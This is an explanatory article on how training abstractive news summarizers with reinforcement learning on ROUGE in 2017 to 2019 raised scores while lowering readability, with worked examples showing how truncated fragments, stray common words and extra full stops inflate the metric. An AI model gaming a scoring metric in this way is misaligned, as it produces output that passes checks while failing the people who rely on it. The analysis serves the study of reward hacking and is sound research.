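# Training Summarizers on ROUGE: Higher Scores and Less Readable Summaries, 2017 to 2019

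## How neural summarizers were trained and scored

An automatic summarizer is a computer program that shortens a text while keeping its main content. An extractive summarizer selects sentences or phrases from the source and joins them. An abstractive summarizer writes its summary word by word and can use words that are not in the source. By 2017 the leading abstractive systems were neural networks, and researchers compared them mostly by ROUGE, a score based on how many words a machine summary shares with a human-written one. That year a team at Salesforce Research used reinforcement learning to train a network directly on ROUGE. Its scores rose, but human readers found the summaries much harder to read. Over the next two years, other groups repeated the method, fixed it or found alternatives to it.

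### The network

The standard abstractive summarizer of the time was an encoder-decoder, a design that researchers adopted from machine translation. The encoder, a recurrent network, processes the article one word at a time and updates a vector of numbers, the hidden state, at each step. This gives every word in the article a vector that represents it in context. The decoder, a second recurrent network, produces the summary. At each step, it takes the previous word of the summary as input and outputs a probability for every word in a fixed vocabulary. The main model in *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) used a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

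Attention connects the two networks. Before each new word, the decoder computes a weight for every word of the article. The weights add up to one, and the decoder uses the weighted average of the encoder's vectors to help predict the next word. If the summary so far is "Germany" and the weights are high on "victorious" and "win" in the article, "beat" becomes a likely next word.

A fixed vocabulary leaves out many names, which is a problem for summarizing news. The plain network could only replace a missing name with a placeholder for an unknown word. Rare words caused errors even when the vocabulary contained them. In one example from See and colleagues, an article described the Nigerian president's plan to "thwart" criminals, and the network wrote that his administration would destabilize the country's economy.

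The remedy was a copy mechanism, also called a pointer. At each step the network of See and colleagues computes a number between 0 and 1, p_gen, which divides the probability between writing a word from the vocabulary and copying one from the article:

P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · (total attention weight on w in the article)

Suppose p_gen is 0.2 and a surname outside the vocabulary carries 0.6 of the attention. The surname then gets a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, where the plain network would have given it zero. In practice, the finished network mostly copied when it wrote summaries, with an average p_gen of 0.17, compared with about 0.53 at the end of training. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) describes the Salesforce network, which had a similar switch, but its training data specified copying for named entities and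 for words outside the vocabulary.

These networks also produced repetitive summaries. When Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, first trained them to write summaries of several sentences, the networks repeated phrases and sometimes whole sentences. In one summary, the first and third sentences were the same. They suspected that the decoder lost track of which parts of the article it had already used, and they reduced the repetition by lowering the attention weights on words that had already received a lot of attention. See and colleagues instead added a penalty for attending to the same place twice, which removed nearly all the repetition. Paulus and colleagues gave the decoder a second attention mechanism over its own earlier states, and at decoding time they also prevented any three-word sequence from occurring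 twice (trigram blocking). All of this repetition came from networks trained without ROUGE as a reward, so a repetitive summary from a ROUGE-trained network is not by itself evidence against the reward.

### The data

Most of the experiments used CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news stories from the two outlets' websites, each with a few bullet-point highlights written by people. Another group had turned the highlights into fill-in-the-blank questions for reading comprehension. Nallapati and colleagues put each story's bullets back in their original order and treated them as a summary. Paulus and colleagues counted 287,113 training pairs, 13,368 validation pairs and 11,490 test pairs. Other papers give training counts that differ by a few hundred, presumably because of small preprocessing differences. See and colleagues counted an average of 781 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in 39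 sentences per article, and 56 tokens in just under four sentences per reference summary. Each article has one reference summary.

The dataset has two versions. The anonymized version replaces each named entity with a code, so "The United Nations" might become "@entity5", while the plain version keeps the names. Nallapati and colleagues used the anonymized version, as did the Salesforce team. See and colleagues used the plain one.

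Scores on the anonymized and plain-text versions are not comparable. The lead-3 baseline, which uses an article's first three sentences as its summary, scores 39.2 on ROUGE-1, 15.7 on ROUGE-2 and 35.5 on ROUGE-L with anonymized text, but 40.3, 17.7 and 36.6 with plain text. See and colleagues suggest that multi-word names cause the difference, since a correct "United Nations" counts as two matching words and a matching pair in plain text but only as a single token after anonymization. In 2017, an improvement of one or two points was enough to be a paper's main result. See and colleagues allowed for the difference between versions by claiming an improvement of at least two points, although their best model scored about four points higher than the earlier abstractive system.

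Lead-3 is also a hard baseline to beat because news articles put the important facts first. The best model from See and colleagues scored 39.5 on ROUGE-1, slightly below Lead-3.

### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced the score in *ROUGE* (2004). The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. ROUGE is a family of measures, and the summarization papers report three of them. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the machine summary and the reference share. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

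Each count yields three numbers, for which Cao (2021), in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency*, gives the formulas. Recall is the number of matches divided by the number of units (words or pairs) in the reference. Precision divides the same matches by the number of units in the machine summary. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

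Recall alone favours long summaries, because extra words can add matches but never remove any. Older evaluations therefore cut every summary to a fixed length. The right length differs between datasets, so Nallapati and colleagues reported F1 on full summaries instead, and later work on CNN/Daily Mail did the same.

In an invented example, the reference is "the council approved a new budget for schools" (eight words, seven pairs) and the machine summary is "the city council approved a larger budget for public schools" (ten words, nine pairs). Seven words match (the, council, approved, a, budget, for, schools), so precision is 7/10, recall is 7/8 and ROUGE-1 is 77.8 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs match ("council approved", "approved a" and "budget for"), so precision is 3/9, recall is 3/7 and ROUGE-2 is 37.5. The seven matching words appear in the same order in both sentences,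 so ROUGE-L is also 77.8.

Now keep the ten words and change their order.

| Machine summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the city council approved a larger budget for public schools | 77.8 | 37.5 | 77.8 |
| for public schools the city council approved a larger budget | 77.8 | 25.0 | 55.6 |
| schools budget public a for approved the larger council city | 77.8 | 0.0 | 22.2 |

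ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so the gibberish in the last row scores as high as the sentence. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L both fall for the last row, but they also fall for the middle row, which is good English. They measure agreement with the word order of the reference, so grammar affects them only when it affects that agreement.

Lin (2004) was aware of part of this. His workshop slides describe matches of longer word sequences as an estimate of fluency, and give an example where the estimate fails. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the summaries "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" match the same number of single words and word pairs, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L scores the first higher because its longest common subsequence with the reference has three words, while the second's has two.

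Two scoring details affect how the published numbers should be read. Paulus and colleagues computed ROUGE with stemming, which strips word endings so that "kill" and "killed" count as a match. As Dong (2018) explains in *A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods*, ROUGE-L scores a summary of several sentences by adding up the matches found for each reference sentence separately. The order of the sentences therefore affects the score less than the order of the words within them.

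Dong also raises a more basic difficulty, that people usually disagree about the ideal summary of a text. See and colleagues give an example from the dataset in which the reference summary reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". "Smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would also be a valid summary of the article, but it scores zero on ROUGE against that reference.

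### Training word by word

Before 2017 the usual way to train a summarizer was maximum likelihood (ML). At each position of the reference summary, the network receives the article and all the reference words up to that point, and training raises the probability of the reference word that comes next. If y is the reference and x the article, the loss is

L_ml = − Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x)

with the sum running over all positions t. A reference word to which the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Each word gets its own correction, which makes this a dense and stable training signal. It also makes the network a language model of news highlights, conditioned on the article.

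Paulus and colleagues gave two reasons why a low L_ml does not guarantee a high ROUGE score. One is exposure bias, a term from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015). During training the network always continues a correct, human-written text, but in use it continues its own output, where an early error can lead to more errors.

The other reason is that an article has many valid summaries, but L_ml treats only the one in the dataset as correct. In the council budget example, a network that favors "schools will get a new budget" incurs a loss at the first word, because the reference has "the" there. ROUGE would at least give credit for the words in common, wherever they appear. This argument is sound but limited, as the smuggling example shows. ROUGE gives reduced credit for a reordering and none for a paraphrase in different words, so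 a network trained on it still depends on the single reference, though less strictly.

### Training on the score

ROUGE cannot directly replace L_ml. Training a neural network requires a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights improves the objective fastest. ROUGE is computed from the words the network chooses, and a tiny change in the weights usually changes none of them, so the score is flat almost everywhere and jumps where a word changes.

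REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, gets around this by working on the expected score. Let p(s) be the probability that the network gives to a whole summary s, and r(s) the reward, here the ROUGE score of s. The expected reward is J = Σ p(s) · r(s), summed over all possible summaries. Only p depends on the network's weights. Since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p,

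∇J = Σ r(s) · ∇p(s) = Σ p(s) · r(s) · ∇log p(s)

The last expression is an average over summaries drawn from the network. One can therefore estimate it without differentiating ROUGE, by sampling one summary from the network, scoring it, and multiplying the score by ∇log p(s).

Ranzato and colleagues had already trained a headline generator this way, with ROUGE-2 recall as the reward. An untrained network, picking from thousands of words at each step, had almost no chance of producing a good headline, so they trained with ML first and then introduced the reward gradually. ROUGE-2 rose from 13.0 to 16.2, but on BLEU, the overlap score used in machine translation, the ROUGE-trained network got 5.8, while the network trained by ML alone got 8.2. BLEU is based on precision, and a recall reward doesn't penalize superfluous words, which may explain part of the drop.

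Plain REINFORCE has a practical weakness: the estimates are very noisy. ROUGE is never negative, so any sampled summary with a single matching word gets a push upward, and only the size of the push distinguishes good from bad. The cure is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. As long as b does not depend on the sampled summary, this leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all summaries always add up to one:

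Σ p(s) · b · ∇log p(s) = b · ∇Σ p(s) = b · ∇1 = 0

Ranzato and colleagues trained a small additional model to predict a suitable baseline. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, found something simpler. They let the network write a second text greedily, taking the most probable word at every step, and used the reward of that text as b. The only extra cost is one more pass through the network. Paulus and colleagues adopted this self-critical training for summaries, with ROUGE-L as the reward in their main experiments. Written as a loss to minimize, it is

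L_rl = (r(greedy) − r(sample)) · Σ log p(sample)

where the sum runs over the words of the sampled summary, each with its probability given the article and the sampled words before it. The two rewards count as constants when one takes the gradient.

Suppose the sampled summary has a ROUGE score of 0.42 (on a scale of 0 to 1), the greedy one scores 0.38, and the log-probabilities of the sample's 50 words add up to −60. The loss is (0.38 − 0.42) × (−60) = 2.4. Training reduces the loss by bringing the sum closer to zero, which makes the sampled summary more probable. At −59, for example, the loss would be 2.36. If the sampled summary had scored 0.34, the factor would have been +0.04, and training would have made it less probable. If the two scores are equal, the factor is zero and the probability doesn't change.

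Suppose the network gave a sampled word a probability of 0.2. Under ML, a reference word with that probability receives an upward push of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 on its raw score, the number that the network converts into a probability. Under the self-critical loss, the push is 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032. Ranzato and colleagues describe the sampled word as a surrogate target. The network trains on its own output as if it were the reference, with a weight that is positive when the output scores higher than the greedy summary and negative when it scores lower.

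Every word in the summary gets the same weight. If the sample scored higher because its opening sentence named the right council and the right budget, but it then ended with "in the. And.", those stray words get the same factor of 0.04 as the words that raised the score. ML training, by contrast, corrects each word separately. Rennie and colleagues tried giving each word its own baseline: the reward for the text the network produces by keeping the sampled words up to that point and completing the rest greedily. This brought no significant further gain on image captions, but nearly all captions in that kind of data fit within 15 words. A news summary of 50 or more words leaves far more room for the wrong words to be credited.

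Over many samples the misplaced credit should average out. A word that doesn't affect ROUGE will appear in winning and losing summaries about equally often, so its pushes up and down will roughly cancel, which keeps the network from learning stray endings purely by accident. But if a stray word happens to match the reference, the average push is upward. And when a clean ending and a broken one score the same, nothing in L_rl favours the clean one. Paulus and colleagues saw this risk and also trained a version that kept L_ml in the objective alongside the reward.

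## Training on ROUGE alone: the Salesforce experiment of 2017

Training on ROUGE alone, without the maximum-likelihood loss L_ml, is the simpler test of how a ROUGE reward affects a summarizer. Paulus and colleagues trained a network by maximum likelihood, then continued training from those weights with ROUGE as the only objective, and compared the results. They posted the first version of their paper in May 2017 and published a revised version in 2018 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Both versions report the same ROUGE scores for the two networks, but the human study changed.

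### One network, two objectives

The encoder consists of two LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that can hold information over many steps. One processes the article forwards and the other backwards, so the vector for each word reflects the text on both sides of it. The decoder is a third LSTM, with attention over both the article and its own earlier states.

The attention over the article includes a correction against returning to the same place. At step t the network computes a raw score e for every article word i, takes its exponential, and divides by the sum of that word's exponentials from all earlier steps:

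e′(t, i) = exp(e(t, i)) / [exp(e(1, i)) + … + exp(e(t−1, i))]

It then rescales these values so that they add up to one. Suppose two article words both have an exponential of 4 at the third step, but the first had 4 at each of the two earlier steps and the second had 1. The first gets 4/8 = 0.5 and the second gets 4/2 = 2, so the word the decoder has used less receives four times the weight.

The attention over the decoder's own states has no such correction. Paulus and colleagues tested it before they turned to reinforcement learning. They kept it for CNN/Daily Mail, where it raised ROUGE-1 from 37.86 to 38.30, but left it out for a second dataset, of New York Times articles, where it lowered ROUGE-1 from 44.26 to 43.86.

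The ML stage differed from the textbook method in that, at each position, the network had a 25% chance of receiving its own previous word instead of the reference word. This reduces exposure bias, so the ML network in the comparison already had some practice continuing its own text. For the RL stage, Paulus and colleagues started from the best ML weights, cut the learning rate to a tenth, and used self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the reward. They tested every network with trigram blocking and a beam search of width 5, which keeps the five most probable partial summaries at each step instead of only one.

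The comparison is fairly clean because the two networks share their architecture, data and decoding, and the RL network began as a good ML network. It had more training in total, but it didn't have to learn to write from scratch on a sparse reward. If its summaries were less readable, it had lost some of its earlier ability to write readable ones.

### The gain in ROUGE

| Dataset | Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
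|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | ML | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | RL | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 |
| New York Times | ML | 44.26 | 27.43 | 40.41 |
| New York Times | RL | 47.22 | 30.51 | 43.27 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 rose by 2.86 points, ROUGE-2 by 0.94 and ROUGE-L by 3.59. The largest gain was on ROUGE-L, which was the reward. These gains suggest that the RL summaries contained more of the reference's words, largely in the right order, but not many more of its two-word phrases. A summary can make such gains by including words from the reference with gaps between them.

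These were large steps for the time. The earlier abstractive system from Nallapati and colleagues had scored 35.46 on ROUGE-1, 5.70 points below the RL network. The ML network had already gained 2.84 of those points, so the reward accounted for about half. On anonymized text, the ML network was below the lead-3 baseline on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 and level with it on ROUGE-L. Adding the reward put the RL network two points above lead-3 on ROUGE-1 and more than three above it on ROUGE-L, but only level on ROUGE-2. This comparison assumes that the lead-3 and network scores were computed with the same settings. Lead-3 summaries consist of sentences by professional journalists, so a network's summaries could score higher on ROUGE on this dataset and still be much worse to read.

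The New York Times dataset pairs articles from 1996 to 2007 with abstracts. Paulus and colleagues trained on the oldest 589,284 pairs and tested on the newest 32,739. The abstracts average 40 tokens, compared with 53 for the CNN/Daily Mail highlights, and paraphrase the article more. On this dataset, the reward raised ROUGE-1 by 2.96 points, ROUGE-2 by 3.08 and ROUGE-L by 2.86. The smaller gain in ROUGE-2 on CNN/Daily Mail was therefore not a general effect of training on ROUGE-L. Paulus and colleagues reported no human ratings for the New York Times summaries, so it is unknown whether these also became harder to read.

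### The loss in readability

For the published human study, Paulus and colleagues randomly selected 100 articles from the CNN/Daily Mail test set. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it is) and from 1 to 10 for relevance (how well it captures the important parts of the article). The workers did not know which system had produced each summary.

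| Rating | ML | RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, first version | 7.88 | 5.43 | −2.45 |
| Readability, published version | 6.76 | 4.18 | −2.58 |
| Relevance, published version | 7.14 | 6.32 | −0.82 |

The first version of the study also used 100 random articles but rated only readability. Both networks scored more than a point higher than in the later version, but the gap between them was almost the same. The first version also rated the human-written references, which scored 9.85, about two points above the ML summaries and more than four above the RL summaries.

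I would expect a fall in readability to be the easier of the two results to explain, because ROUGE-L measures good writing only indirectly.

The fall in relevance is stranger, because overlap with a reference is supposed to measure content, yet the raters thought the summaries with more overlap captured the content less well. In *Your TLDR by an ai* (2017), the Salesforce blog post announcing the work, Paulus, Xiong and Socher credited the ROUGE reward with helping summaries include all the important information. The later relevance ratings don't support that claim for the network trained on the reward alone.

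Bad writing may have lowered the relevance scores too. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, reanalysed the ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between readability and relevance. They suggest that an unreadable summary conveys very little information. If so, the RL network may have selected content just as well as the ML network did, but presented it so badly that readers couldn't use it. The ratings are also consistent with a real loss of content.

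### Truncated endings

The most common fault Paulus and colleagues saw in the RL summaries was a run of short, truncated sentences near the end. In their example, which compares summaries of a report on the racing driver Jenson Button, the RL summary has the highest ROUGE-1 score and the most broken ending.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. Although ROUGE-2 is more sensitive to local word order because it counts matching word pairs, the resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. They mention the trial only briefly, without scores or ratings, and don't explain the result.

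Part of the explanation may be that F1 is only a weak brake on length. With m matches, n units in the summary and k in the reference, the formula for F1 reduces to

F1 = 2m / (n + k)

Adding one unit that has a probability q of matching changes the expected score to 2(m + q) / (n + k + 1). This is an increase whenever q is greater than m / (n + k), which is half the current F1. At a ROUGE-2 score of 16, another word pair raises the score on average if it has a better than 8% chance of matching. A network can therefore keep raising its expected score long after it has used its best material, and there is no penalty for an incomplete sentence when the length limit cuts it off.

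This assumes that the reward was F1, like the reported scores. It also doesn't explain why the effect was apparently weaker with ROUGE-L than with ROUGE-2. The threshold for ROUGE-L is higher, at nearly 20% for a score of 39, but single words match more easily than pairs.

Trigram blocking may also have contributed to the broken endings. When a network is about to repeat a three-word sequence near the end, the rule forces it to choose a less probable word or end the sentence early. The ML network used the same rule and got much better ratings, so blocking alone can't explain the difference. But if RL made the network more repetitive, the rule would have turned some of that repetition into fragments. All the rated summaries were decoded with the rule, so the study can't show how much of the damage blocking caused.

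### How far to trust the ratings

Paulus and colleagues reported no significance test and no measure of agreement between raters. For readability, a rough calculation can partly make up for this. On a scale from 1 to 10, the standard deviation of the scores is at most 4.5, reached when half the summaries score 1 and half score 10. With 100 articles, the standard error is then at most 0.45 for each average and 0.64 for the difference between two independent averages. Even in this extreme case, the readability gap of 2.58 is four times the standard error of the difference, while the relevance gap of 0.82 is only 1.3 times as large. With a more realistic standard deviation of 2, the relevance gap would be nearly three times the standard error, so the fall in relevance is probably real but less certain.

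The calculation accounts for chance in the choice of articles, but not for the raters' habits. If a few workers did most of the rating, their tastes would strongly affect the scores. The raters also saw the human-written reference, unlabelled, next to the machine summaries. Comparison with a polished text may have made the broken summaries look worse and widened the readability gap. If anything, the reference should have raised the RL network's relevance scores, because that network's summaries shared more words with it.

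The result is also limited because it comes from one research group and one dataset, with a single score for each objective and no spread over repeated runs. *About "A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization"*, by a developer who posts as pltrdy, describes an early, inconclusive attempt to replicate it in OpenNMT, an open-source translation toolkit. With the mixed objective and the product of the three ROUGE scores as the reward, the reimplementation reached a ROUGE-1 of 37.4, below even the published ML network. Training on the reward alone "raised some issues", which pltrdy did not specify, and pltrdy later reported trouble reproducing the paper. This is little evidence about readability, but it suggests that the published gains were not easy to obtain.

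Scialom and colleagues also checked ROUGE more directly, by pooling the summaries from the ML, RL and mixed systems and comparing each one's ROUGE scores with its ratings. The rank correlations with readability were between 0.12 and 0.14, and those with relevance were 0.18 for all three kinds of ROUGE. A score from BERT, a pretrained language model, correlated somewhat better with readability, at 0.21, but less well with relevance, at 0.08.

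The correlation between ROUGE and readability was weak but positive, even though the system with the highest average ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L had the lowest average readability. Both can be true if, among the summaries from any one system, those with higher ROUGE scores tend to be a little more readable. In that case, choosing the higher-scoring of two summaries from the ML network might help slightly. But training a network to raise the score may not produce better summaries, because training can raise it in ways that were rare in the ML network's output.

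Paulus and colleagues wrote in their blog post that ROUGE generally correlates well with human judgement. However, *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), which Xiong and Socher co-wrote, compares ROUGE with human scores for 13 systems on 100 articles and finds a weak correlation overall, with a moderate one for extractive systems.

### The headline number

The abstract of the published paper uses "our model" for two different networks. One sentence gives a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 for "our model", and the next reports that human evaluation shows "our model" to produce higher-quality summaries. The network that scored 41.16 was trained on ROUGE alone, and raters liked it least of the three systems. They favoured the network trained with the mixed objective, which had a lower ROUGE-1 score. A reader of the abstract alone would conclude that the same network achieved the record score and produced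 the better summaries.

Paulus and colleagues are clearer in their blog post of 11 May 2017. They attribute the score of 41.16 to "RL only", describe the summaries from their highest-scoring models as "barely-readable", and recommend the mixed model for actual use. They also call for better metrics for evaluating and training summarizers.

The press coverage focused on the score. MIT Technology Review's *An Algorithm Summarizes Lengthy Text Surprisingly Well* (2017), published the day after the blog post, described the system as dramatically better than any earlier one, as measured by a common software tool. Socher told the magazine that he had perhaps never seen such a large improvement on any language task. The article notes that some of the system's other summaries were "sloppier and less coherent", but it doesn't connect this to the score or mention that the network with the highest score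 had the worst readability ratings.

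## How broken sentences can raise a ROUGE score: one summary worked through

Fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps." raise the ROUGE-1 score of the summary of the Jenson Button article, although they tell a reader almost nothing and a reward based on overlap with a good summary might be expected to discourage them. Paulus and colleagues print the reference summary beside the outputs of their three networks, and the texts are short enough to check by hand. They report ROUGE-1 scores of 41.58 for the ML network, 44.00 for the network with the mixed objective and 50.00 for the RL network.

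### Counting the matches

The reference summary has four sentences and 61 words, counting hyphenated words as two. According to it, Button missed his 100th race start for McLaren because of a failure in the car's energy recovery system (ERS), then spent much of the Bahrain Grand Prix commenting on Twitter. Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of his team-mate Nico Rosberg at every race that season, and Formula 1 would go to Azerbaijan the next season.

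The RL summary opens with two complete sentences, one about the missed race and one about Button's miserable weekend. It then breaks down into two half-sentences about Rosberg, followed by "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It ends with "In." and "And." among loose full stops.

ROUGE-1 counts a word as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The table adds one part of the RL summary at a time and gives the score after each.

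| Part of the RL summary | Words | Matches | ROUGE-1 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence, on the missed race | 20 | 12 | 29.6 |
| "It capped a miserable weekend for the Briton." | 8 | 1 | 29.2 |
| "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain." | 11 | 11 | 48.0 |
| The fragments from "Lewis Hamilton has." to "And." | 15 | 5 | 50.4 |

The five matches in the fragments are "Lewis", "Hamilton", "In", "race" and "And". The reference also contains "has" and "the", but earlier parts of the summary have already matched every occurrence of those words.

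The second sentence is ordinary English and lowers the score slightly, while the fragments raise it by 2.4 points. The largest gain comes from the false claim that Button finished ahead of Rosberg, although according to the summary's own first sentence he never reached the start. All eleven words of the claim match, mostly because the reference has a sentence about Hamilton beating Rosberg. The summary puts Button in Hamilton's place, but ROUGE-1 still counts "Button" as a match because the name is also in the reference.

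The hand count gives 50.4, while the published score is 50.00. The difference comes from stemming and from the anonymized text, in which a full name is a single token. If "Lewis Hamilton" and "Bahrain Grand Prix" each count as one token and "making" matches "make", the reference has 56 tokens and the hand count matches all three published scores exactly.

| Summary | Tokens | Matches | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
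| ML | 45 | 21 | 41.58 |
| ML+RL | 44 | 22 | 44.00 |
| RL, without the fragments | 38 | 23 | 48.94 |
| RL, complete | 52 | 27 | 50.00 |

Punctuation counts for nothing here, so the loose full stops in the RL summary are free.

On this count, the fragments at the end of the RL summary add 1.06 points, a small part of its 8.42-point lead over the ML summary. Without them, the RL summary would still have scored well above the other two. This example gives no reason to think that fragments produced most of the network's gain in ROUGE.

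### When extra words pay

The break-even rule for a single added word also works for a whole run of words. With n words in the summary and k in the reference, adding d words with a matches among them gives

new F1 = [(n + k) · F1 + d · (2a/d)] / (n + k + d)

This is a weighted average of the old F1 and twice the match rate of the added words, a/d, so the score rises whenever a/d is greater than F1/2. The Button summary scored 48.0 without the fragments, so adding them would raise the score if more than 24% of their words matched. Of their 15 words, 5 matched, or 33%.

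That rate is much lower than the earlier text's 24 matches in 39 words, so precision fell from 61.5% to 53.7%. But recall rose from 39.3% to 47.5%, because five more words of the reference now had a match, and this gain outweighed the loss in precision.

By the same formula, the final "And." adds 1.3 points on its own. The network has no access to the reference when it writes, so it can only learn which words tend to raise the score. At a score near 50, a lone "And." raises the score on average if more than about a quarter of the references contain an "and" that the summary has not yet matched. Common words are likely to match, since four sentences of English news will probably contain "in" whatever the story. A phrase like "2,000 laps" helps only if the reference mentions laps. Each common word counts only as many times as the reference uses it, so the second "In." in the Button summary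 gained nothing.

A few correct names followed by little else can also raise ROUGE-2, which is based on matching word pairs. Up to "at Bahrain", 9 of the summary's 38 pairs match, which gives a ROUGE-2 score of 18.4. The fragments add 15 pairs, of which only "Lewis Hamilton" and "Hamilton has" match, but the score is so low that these two matches are enough to raise it to 19.5.

If the summary had kept its first sentence and continued with "Lewis Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race," it would have had 26 matches in 34 words. Its ROUGE-1 score would have been 54.7, higher than the RL summary's, with 20 fewer words. Adding fragments therefore scores better than adding nothing, but worse than adding a well-written sentence with the right content. To write that sentence, the network would have to select the same fact as the reference and attach it to the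 right driver. If it can't do that reliably, adding a handful of likely words is the next best way to raise the score.

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, built a system that deliberately strings together likely words from the article. Its broken sentences scored slightly higher than a leading summarizer's output on CNN/Daily Mail, with 46.71 against 46.67 on ROUGE-1 and 43.56 against 43.54 on ROUGE-L.

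### Word order and full stops

The RL network's reward was ROUGE-L. Because ROUGE-L is sensitive to word order, stray words should raise the score less, but that depends on how the scorer handles a text of several sentences.

The simpler method ignores sentence boundaries and finds the longest common subsequence of the two complete texts. Up to "at Bahrain", the Button summary has 19 words that match the reference in the same order, for a score of 38.0. Only two of the 15 words in the fragments, "race" and "In", add to the match. That is 13%, below the break-even rate of 19%, so the score falls to 36.5. "Lewis Hamilton" doesn't help because it comes before "has out-qualified and finished ahead" in the reference but after the corresponding words in the summary, so the subsequence can't include both.

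Lin's *ROUGE* defines a second method for summaries of several sentences. For each reference sentence, it finds the longest common subsequence with each summary sentence, then counts the words of the reference sentence that belong to any of these subsequences. It adds up these counts over all the reference sentences and uses the total to compute precision and recall as usual.

Take the reference sentence about Hamilton and Rosberg, which has 19 words. The RL summary matches 13 of them by this method, with pieces from five different sentences:

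- The opening sentence about the missed race supplies "race".
- "Button has out-qualified." supplies "has out-qualified".
- "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain." supplies everything except "Bahrain".
- "Lewis Hamilton has." adds the name.
- "And." adds the "and" from the middle of the reference sentence.

None of the five conveys the reference's point, and the pieces are in the wrong order, but together they cover more than two thirds of the sentence. Over the whole summary, the fragments raise the pooled matches from 23 to 27 and the score from 46.0 to 47.0. Breaking ties or counting repeated words differently changes these totals a little, but the score rises each time.

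The fragments thus lower one version of ROUGE-L and raise the other. This happens because words after a full stop no longer have to follow the words before it in the reference. An example from Lin's paper shows how large the effect can be. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", "the gunman police killed" scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, because only one of its two halves can match in order at a time. With a full stop after "gunman", each half becomes its own sentence and matches in full, so the pool contains all four words and the score is 1.

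If every word is a separate sentence, word order no longer affects the ROUGE-L score. The scrambled council summary that began "schools budget public a for" scored 22.2 on ROUGE-L as a single sentence. With a full stop after each word, it would score 77.8, the same as on ROUGE-1. As long as no word occurs twice in either text, adding a full stop cannot reduce the pooled matches, and it does not add to the length. Training a network on this version of ROUGE-L does not penalize breaking a sentence in two, and can reward it when the next likely word would be out of order.

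### The version used as the reward

Paulus and colleagues say only that they used "the ROUGE-L score" as the reward. They don't say whether this was the whole-text version or the one that pools matches by sentence, so the explanation based on full stops is an inference.

The test-set scores that Paulus and colleagues report almost certainly come from the pooled version or something close to it. In *OrderSum*, Kwon and Lee (2025) treated each summary as one continuous text, and the lead-3 baseline scored 25.08 on ROUGE-L for plain-text CNN/Daily Mail. See and colleagues had reported 36.6 for the same baseline on plain text, although the two ROUGE-1 scores are nearly equal, at 40.14 and 40.3. *ROUGE score*, the PyPI page for Google's Python version of the scorer, confirms that See and colleagues reported the version that splits summaries into sentences. Paulus and colleagues report 35.5 for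 lead-3 on anonymized text, which is much closer to 36.6 than to 25.08.

Kwon and Lee also show how much sentence order matters when ROUGE-L is computed without regard to sentence boundaries. They took extractive summaries that an algorithm had chosen for high overlap with the reference, and rearranged each summary's sentences to get the best ROUGE-L score. The average ROUGE-L score rose from 39.98 to 44.11, while ROUGE-1 stayed at 56.29. Training on this version of ROUGE-L would have rewarded the Salesforce network for putting its content in the reference's order, which the pooled version barely does.

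But the test scores don't show how ROUGE-L was computed during training. Self-critical training scores two summaries per article, and Paulus and colleagues trained on 50 articles at a time, so each step required 100 ROUGE-L scores. Researchers sometimes use a faster, simpler program during training than for the final evaluation, and a whole-text comparison is the easier one to write.

If the reward was the whole-text F1, the ending of the Button summary lowered it. The fragments would then need another explanation, such as trigram blocking or the way self-critical training rewards every word of a winning summary. Even so, adding likely words could raise the reward on average while lowering it on this article.

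An F1 reward seems more likely than one based on recall alone, although recall alone would also explain the fragments, which raise recall from 31.1% to 34.4% on the whole-text count. Lin notes that the official evaluations of his time, the Document Understanding Conferences, weighted ROUGE-L so heavily towards recall that precision had no effect on the score. However, a network rewarded only for recall should keep writing until it reaches the length limit, and Paulus and colleagues report this behaviour for the ROUGE-2 reward but not for ROUGE-L.

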